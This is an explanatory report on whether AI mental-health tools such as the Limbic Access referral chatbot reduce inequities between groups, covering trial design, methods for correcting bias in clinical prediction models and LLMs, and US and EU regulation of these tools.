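The best evidence that an AI tool can reach underserved groups comes from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves, usually through a form on a local service's website. Some services added Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects the same information in conversation, responds with empathetic messages and adapts its clinical questions to the patient. Habicht and colleagues compared services with and without the chatbot in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*.

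The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent review of the paper, reports that the researchers matched 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that used an ordinary online form and had similar referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. They counted referrals in the three months before and the three months after the chatbot's launch, about 129,400 in all.

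| Group | Change in referrals with the chatbot | Change in matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% |

The overall figure for the chatbot services is probably too low. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070, an increase of 17.5%. The error may have come from dividing the rise by the later total instead of the earlier one, which gives 15%.

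The larger rises among minority patients are encouraging, and The Mental Elf reports no significant effect on waiting times, but the services were not chosen at random. A service that buys a new referral tool may also be advertising more or working with local community groups, and matching on past referrals would not remove that difference. The number of independent comparisons is also closer to the 28 services than to the 129,400 patients. The nonbinary figure needs particular care because a small starting number can produce a large percentage rise, and a change in how the website asked about gender could have contributed.

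It is also unclear why the chatbot would help. Some patients praised the absence of a human, and people from gender minorities mentioned this more often than other patients. However, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), a commentary in the same journal, points out that the ordinary form involved no human either. It suggests that the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people going through a long list of upsetting questions. In a separate randomised experiment, people rated the chatbot above both a standard form and an interactive one without AI, but they were only imagining they needed therapy.

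*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, another study of Limbic Access, states that some of its authors developed and commercialised the product. Rollwage worked on both that study and the one in *Nature Medicine*. These ties do not make the referral counts wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the comparison, ideally with services that adopt the chatbot in random order.

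#### From referral to recovery

More referrals do not necessarily mean more recoveries. Suppose 100 Black patients used to refer themselves to a service, half of them started treatment and half of those recovered, so 25 recovered in total. If referrals rise to 140 and the same proportions start treatment and recover, 35 will recover. But if the service has no more therapists and only 40% of patients now start treatment, 28 will recover. Sin warns that the chatbot could just move the bottleneck to a later stage of care.

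Dropout could reduce the gain further. *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens* cites research in which people from racial and ethnic minorities were 40% to 80% more likely than others to leave treatment early. Even a large relative increase in treatment can leave most of a gap in place. If the share of Black adults in England who are in treatment rose by 40% from the 8.2% in the 2023/4 survey, it would be about 11.5%, compared with 18.4% of White British adults.

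Sin also worries about people who cannot or will not refer themselves online, who tend to be more severely ill, poorer or less used to the internet. If the chatbot mainly brings in the better-off members of each minority group, ethnic gaps in referrals could shrink without helping the people in greatest need.

*A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* summarises a study by Rollwage and colleagues in which patients who used the Limbic Access chatbot waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than those assessed in the usual way. The summary gives no results by ethnicity or gender, so it does not show whether minority patients also recovered more often. It also does not mention random assignment, so patients who used the chatbot may have differed from the others in ways that affected their recovery.

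### Why trials struggle to compare groups

A randomised trial can measure a chatbot's benefit per user, but it takes far more people to find out whether that benefit differs between groups. The Therabot trial, published in 2025, tested a therapy chatbot built on generative AI and had 210 participants. Suppose that a fifth of the people in a trial of that size belong to minority groups, half of each group get the chatbot, and depression scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' benefits is then:

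5 × √(1/21 + 1/21 + 1/84 + 1/84) = 1.7 points

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold only if the true difference is at least about 2.8 times the standard error, or nearly 5 points. The chatbot in the example at the start of this section lowered scores by 4 points in group A and did nothing for group B, so a trial of 210 people could miss the difference.

Detecting the difference between a 4-point and a 3-point benefit would take about 4,900 people. If half the participants came from minority groups, about 3,100 would be enough. Combining many small minority groups into one would make these numbers easier to reach, but it could hide that the chatbot did not work for one of them.

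A trial's main outcome matters as well as its size. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a randomised trial comparing Limbic Care, an app in which a chatbot guides adults through therapy exercises, with a digital workbook. Engagement is worth measuring because people can't benefit from exercises they don't do. But a group that spends more time with an app may be benefiting more, or may be struggling to get what it needs.

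Researchers could follow patients who used Limbic Access, the English referral chatbot, through treatment without a new trial, because the chatbot attaches their depression and anxiety scores to their referral records and the services already track recovery. This would show whether the additional Black, Asian and nonbinary patients started therapy, stayed in it and got better as often as everyone else.

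## Ways to reduce bias and what the law requires

Developers can correct a biased tool by changing its data, its training or its output, and clinicians can check its advice before acting on it. Most of these remedies shrink some measured gap between groups. Fewer studies show that the disadvantaged group got more accurate results, and none of the experiments below followed patients to see whether they fared better. The law seldom requires such evidence. American rules on AI therapy mostly restrict who may offer it or specify what a chatbot must disclose, rather than how well it must work for each group.

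*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies. All eight that tried to reduce bias reported greater fairness. These results call for some caution because each team chose its own measure of fairness, and only one of the 12 studies concerned a model in routine clinical use.

### Better data and corrected labels

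Adding data helps most when a group is missing from the training data. The same review describes a model that distinguishes burns from healthy skin in photographs. It was 83.4% accurate when trained on African patients and tested on White ones, and 87.5% accurate the other way round. Training on both groups raised accuracy to 99.5%.

Bias is harder to reduce in models that predict depression. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) cites a Chicago study in which models ranked depression risk less accurately for Black and Latina women, even though these women made up most of the data.

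Wong and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead. Earlier models of postpartum depression (depression after childbirth) mostly learned from diagnoses and prescriptions, which depend on who gets care. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, screens all patients after a live birth, so the team trained models to predict the screening result. Their data covered 19,430 patients.

The models flagged patients from racial and ethnic minorities 24 percentage points more often than White patients. Among patients who had screened positive, they missed minority patients 18 points less often than White patients. Models trained on diagnoses had instead tended to assign higher risk to White women.

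Some of the extra flags must have been false alarms, because minority patients had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of screening positive, a difference of at most about 10 percentage points. The models were also weak, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.64. The screening results may have label bias too, because earlier studies found that low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Even so, the study gives developers a practical way to avoid training models on data that reflect unequal access to care.

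### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting (also called reweighing) keeps the records as they are but changes how much each one counts in training. The standard method gives every combination of group and outcome a weight:

weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated / number recorded

Suppose clinicians have recorded depression in 90 of 600 White women and 20 of 400 Black women, or 11% of women overall. If depression were unrelated to race, the records would include 66 depressed White women and 44 depressed Black women. Each depressed White woman therefore gets a weight of 66/90, or 0.73, and each depressed Black woman a weight of 44/20, or 2.2. The model then learns as if 11% of each group were depressed.

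This correction is sensible if the true rates are similar and clinicians have overlooked depression in Black women, but if the rates differ, it trains the model on false information. Three studies of postpartum depression show how much the result depends on the data.

#### Park and colleagues' comparison

The best-known test of ways to reduce bias is a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open* by Yoonyoung Park and colleagues at IBM. Baxter reports in *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare* that the team used data on nearly 600,000 women covered by Medicaid. White women were more likely to have been diagnosed with postpartum depression and to have used mental health services, although other research finds that the condition is more common among minority women. Models trained on these data underestimated Black women's needs, giving them the same predicted risk as White women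 who were in better health.

According to the review by Huang, Galal and colleagues, the original model predicted depression in Black women 0.31 times as often as in White women. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.79 and cut the gap in sensitivity from 19 percentage points to 2. For predicted use of mental health services, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.85.

Reweighting the model could greatly change who is offered treatment. Suppose a health plan offered a preventive appointment to every woman the model flagged, and the model flagged 20% of White women. The original model would flag about 6% of Black women, and the reweighted one about 16%. Reweighting also reduced bias more than removing race from the model did, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models*.

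The smaller gap in sensitivity suggests an improvement for Black women, but only in finding those whom clinicians had already diagnosed. The records cannot show how many of the newly flagged women had undiagnosed depression.

#### Two less favourable results

A New York medical centre came to the opposite conclusion when it prepared its own model for use. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) compared two remedies that only removed race with three that used reweighting. In the 2019 data, clinicians had diagnosed postpartum depression in 788 of 8,007 patients. A version retrained without race missed about 50 of the 788, while the reweighted versions missed between 220 and 270.

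Reweighting did not make the groups more equal. The gap in sensitivity between White and other patients was 3 to 6 percentage points with or without it, and the reweighted models missed many more people in both groups. A lower cut-off might have identified some of them, since the models' AUCs hardly changed.

At Cedars-Sinai, reweighting worked against minority patients. They had screened positive more often than White patients, so the method gave more weight to White patients with positive results. Before reweighting, the models missed minority patients 18 percentage points less often than White patients. Afterward, they missed minority patients 2 points more often. If minority patients really have more depression and more trouble getting care, the original models served them better, even though the reweighted models do better on a measure that rewards equal numbers of flags.

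### Fairness constraints in training

A developer can also make fairness part of what the model learns to achieve. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. Constrained training minimises a sum such as:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

The developer chooses how to measure unfairness and sets λ (lambda), which controls how much accuracy to give up for fairness. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* describes a method called Prejudice Remover, which penalises any statistical link between a person's group and the prediction. Other methods penalise differences in error rates between groups.

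Park's team also tested Prejudice Remover. Baxter reports that it would have directed more resources to Black women than the original model, while Huang, Galal and colleagues classify it as ineffective. Both accounts could be right if it shifted some resources to Black women but left most of the gap in place.

A constraint requires the model to treat groups equally without specifying how. Suppose a model detects depression in 80 of every 100 depressed people in group A and 60 in group B. It can equalise sensitivity by detecting 80 in both groups or 60 in both. The second is easier because it requires no new information about group B, but it leaves 20 more of every 100 depressed people in group A without help and benefits nobody. Similarly, balancing the Twitter data described earlier narrowed the gap mainly by making the model worse for the groups it had served best.

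This objection is weaker when help is rationed. REACH VET flags a fixed share of veterans, so when one person drops off the list, another takes their place. Equalising a rationed list can therefore move help from one group to a needier one. To tell the two cases apart, readers need each group's error rates before and after the change, not just the gap between them.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

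A hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but the hospital can change the score that triggers action. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid addiction treatment, recommends this kind of adjustment for vendor-supplied models. The hospital could, for example, set each group's cut-off so that the model detects 80% of true cases in that group.

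Separate cut-offs for each racial group could have helped with the suicide models that Coley and colleagues tested. Those models missed most Black patients who died by suicide, partly because everyone had the same cut-off. The recorded suicide rates were 2.65 per 10,000 visits for White patients and 0.56 for Black patients. If a health system flagged the riskiest 10% of visits in each group, and this caught half of each group's visits that preceded a suicide, a suicide would follow about 13 in 10,000 flagged visits by White patients and 3 in 10,000 by Black patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged.

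*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* tested this kind of adjustment and four other remedies in four populations. ICREA's *Beyond stereotypes*, a summary of the research, says the uncorrected models predicted depression more often in women, people on low incomes and White people. The corrections helped, but none worked perfectly in every population.

The main objection to using different cut-offs for different racial groups is that two patients with identical records can get different care because of their race. US law forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions made racial classifications harder to defend, though it did not concern medicine. It is unclear how courts would treat a cut-off meant to correct underdiagnosis.

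Using race can also mean assuming that a group average applies to every member. Until 2021, a standard formula for kidney function adjusted Black patients' results upwards, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant. Using a lower depression cut-off for Black women would similarly mean assuming that each of them understates her symptoms. Reweighting is easier to defend on both counts if the finished model does not use race as an input, because patients with the same record then get the same score.

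### Removing race from the inputs

The New York medical centre removed race from its model and retrained it. Sensitivity stayed at 94% in the 2019 data. The change also addressed reviewers' concern that clinicians would not know what to do if the software listed race as a main reason for a patient's risk. The team prioritised sensitivity because a flag would lead only to low-risk help, such as patient education or a referral to a social worker.

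The new model still flagged non-White patients about half as often as White patients in 2019, which closely matched the difference in recorded diagnoses. Liu, Joly and colleagues acknowledge that if clinicians had underdiagnosed non-White patients, the model could perpetuate that underdiagnosis. As with REACH VET 2.0, removing race cannot correct for unequal access to care, which also affects the labels and the other inputs.

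Developers who leave race out of a model still need race data to test it for bias. A hospital that does not record race cannot calculate how many depressed Black patients its tool misses, so it could report finding no racial gap even if one existed.

### Instructions to a language model

People who use a commercial LLM usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing the instructions reduces bias. They labelled each text with an invented identity, such as "Black female youth", and measured how much a model's error rates varied with the label. Since the text and the correct answer stayed the same, the variation came from the model.

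They tried four kinds of instruction on GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. One was to ignore demographics, another was to consider how the answer might change for a different person, and a third was to answer from the perspective of someone from a particular group. The most effective was to say whether the assessment might be biased by the person's race, gender or age, and how the model would adjust for this. The table shows GPT-4's results with that instruction. A gap score of 0 would mean identity made no difference to the error rates.

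| Task | Gap before | Gap after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting stress | 38.2 | 31.6 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Detecting loneliness or feeling like a burden | 32.4 | 28.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Identifying which areas of wellbeing a post concerns | 25.2 | 20.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |

The instruction shrank the gap by 4 to 8 points in every combination of model and task, and overall accuracy, measured by F1, hardly changed. But most of the original gap remained. F1 was also an average over all identities, so it does not show which groups gained. The models are old, and an explicit label may cause more bias than the subtler clues in ordinary messages.

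*Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jamba 1.6, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. The models had to combine information from three posts to explain how a trait such as being Hispanic "positively" or "negatively" affects someone with anxiety. In one condition, the researchers first showed the models examples from a bias test in which the right answer to a leading question is often that nobody can tell.

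According to the abstract, the examples cut bias scores by 66% to 94%, but in the results Gemma's three scores fell by only 26%, 33% and 56%. A direct instruction to avoid bias raised Jamba's score for bias about mental health conditions from 0.344 to 0.520. The evidence on race is especially weak because Claude wrote most of the posts used for it.

The study scored the answers for bias but not for accuracy or usefulness. In one printed pair, Claude's answer without the examples was that the posts described stigma and a lack of open discussion, which might delay treatment. With the examples, its answer listed strong family support and "open discussion" that reduces stigma as advantages of being Hispanic, and presented stigma as a problem only in a closing note. The second answer is more flattering but seems less faithful to the posts, and it still generalises about Hispanic people.

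Instructions can also change how a chatbot replies to someone in distress, as the tests by Gabriel and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues showed.

### Checks by a second model or a clinician

Developers can build an agent workflow, in which several AI components work on a task in turn, instead of relying on one answer. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, studied one built on DeepSeek V3. One component searched the web and drafted a list of possible diagnoses. Another then revised the list using a library of real cases and experts' diagnoses. They tested it on ten emergency cases, none of them psychiatric, changing only whether the patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian.

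The average gap between races in the system's ranking of the most important diagnoses fell from 0.26 to 0.16 places. The share of statistically significant differences rose from 0% to 1.7% (one of 60 comparisons). The workflow narrowed an already small gap, but the study did not test whether its diagnoses were equally accurate for each race. The paper also does not rule out that the library contained the test cases. If it did, the system could have looked up the answers, which it could not do for a new patient.

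A second model could check for bias more directly by running each case again without the patient's identity and alerting a clinician if the advice changes. This would catch a treatment plan that omits medication only when the patient is Black. It would also raise false alarms, because LLMs sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. And it would miss bias from stigmatising notes, since both runs would include them.

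Clinicians can notice things that neither run contains, such as how a patient looks and speaks. But a clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a tool recommends less treatment for a whole group. Hospitals therefore need to ask clinicians to check each case and also review the tool's advice and clinicians' overrides by group.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the rules that come closest to requiring testing by demographic group apply to medical software, and several of them are recommendations or have not yet taken effect. They mostly do not cover general chatbots, which many people use for support.

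| Rule | Main requirement | Testing by group | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Health providers must try to reduce discrimination by decision tools | Not explicitly required | Outside when people use them on their own |
| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Review of many products meant to diagnose or treat illness | Recommended in draft guidance | Outside unless intended for medical use |
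| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | No | Mostly outside unless offered as therapy |
| California | Safety and disclosure rules for companion chatbots | No | Covered if they meet the definition of a companion |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Transparency about automated decisions | Earlier duties to prevent discrimination repealed | Probably outside if they only talk |
| EU AI Act | Risk controls for high-risk systems | Closest to a requirement | Mostly outside the high-risk rules |

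#### Federal rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued under it in 2024 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

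The duty to search for tools depends on their inputs, not their error rates. The cost-based program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for tools that use race could have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital that never compared the program's results across patient groups might not know there was a problem. The rule also does not cover a person who asks ChatGPT for help at home.

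The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness. It usually does not review products that offer only general wellness support, so two similar chatbots can face different rules because one is marketed to treat depression and the other to help users relax. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for treating mental illness. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommended reporting performance by demographic group, but draft guidance is not binding.

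#### State laws

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, bars companies from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The Act does not require anyone to test the permitted uses for bias.

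California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots since January 2026 to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot is AI when users could mistake it for a person. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so the term could include some general chatbots. The state's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals. Neither law requires companies to check whether their safeguards work equally well in different languages, such as Spanish and English.

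Restricting AI therapy can protect people from poor care, including those with few alternatives. But if dedicated therapy apps leave a state while general chatbots remain, people who cannot find a therapist may turn to products not designed or tested for treatment. Determining whether the Illinois law has had this effect, and on which groups, requires evidence beyond the text of the law.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a broader duty, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the Act took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the new law removes that duty, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it drops annual impact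 assessments.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as insurance and access to health care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. It could cover a score that decides who gets a therapy appointment, but probably not a chatbot that only talks to a user. Companies will have to disclose their use of the technology and keep records, or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

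In 2026, Colorado also passed two laws on AI in health care that focus on behavioural and psychiatric care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests by group. It classifies AI in many medical devices and some other systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act lets developers process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

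These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. A general chatbot without a medical purpose usually falls outside the high-risk rules. Its provider must make clear that users are talking to a machine, and developers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks. But the Act does not specifically require them to compare how well their models respond to distress in different groups.
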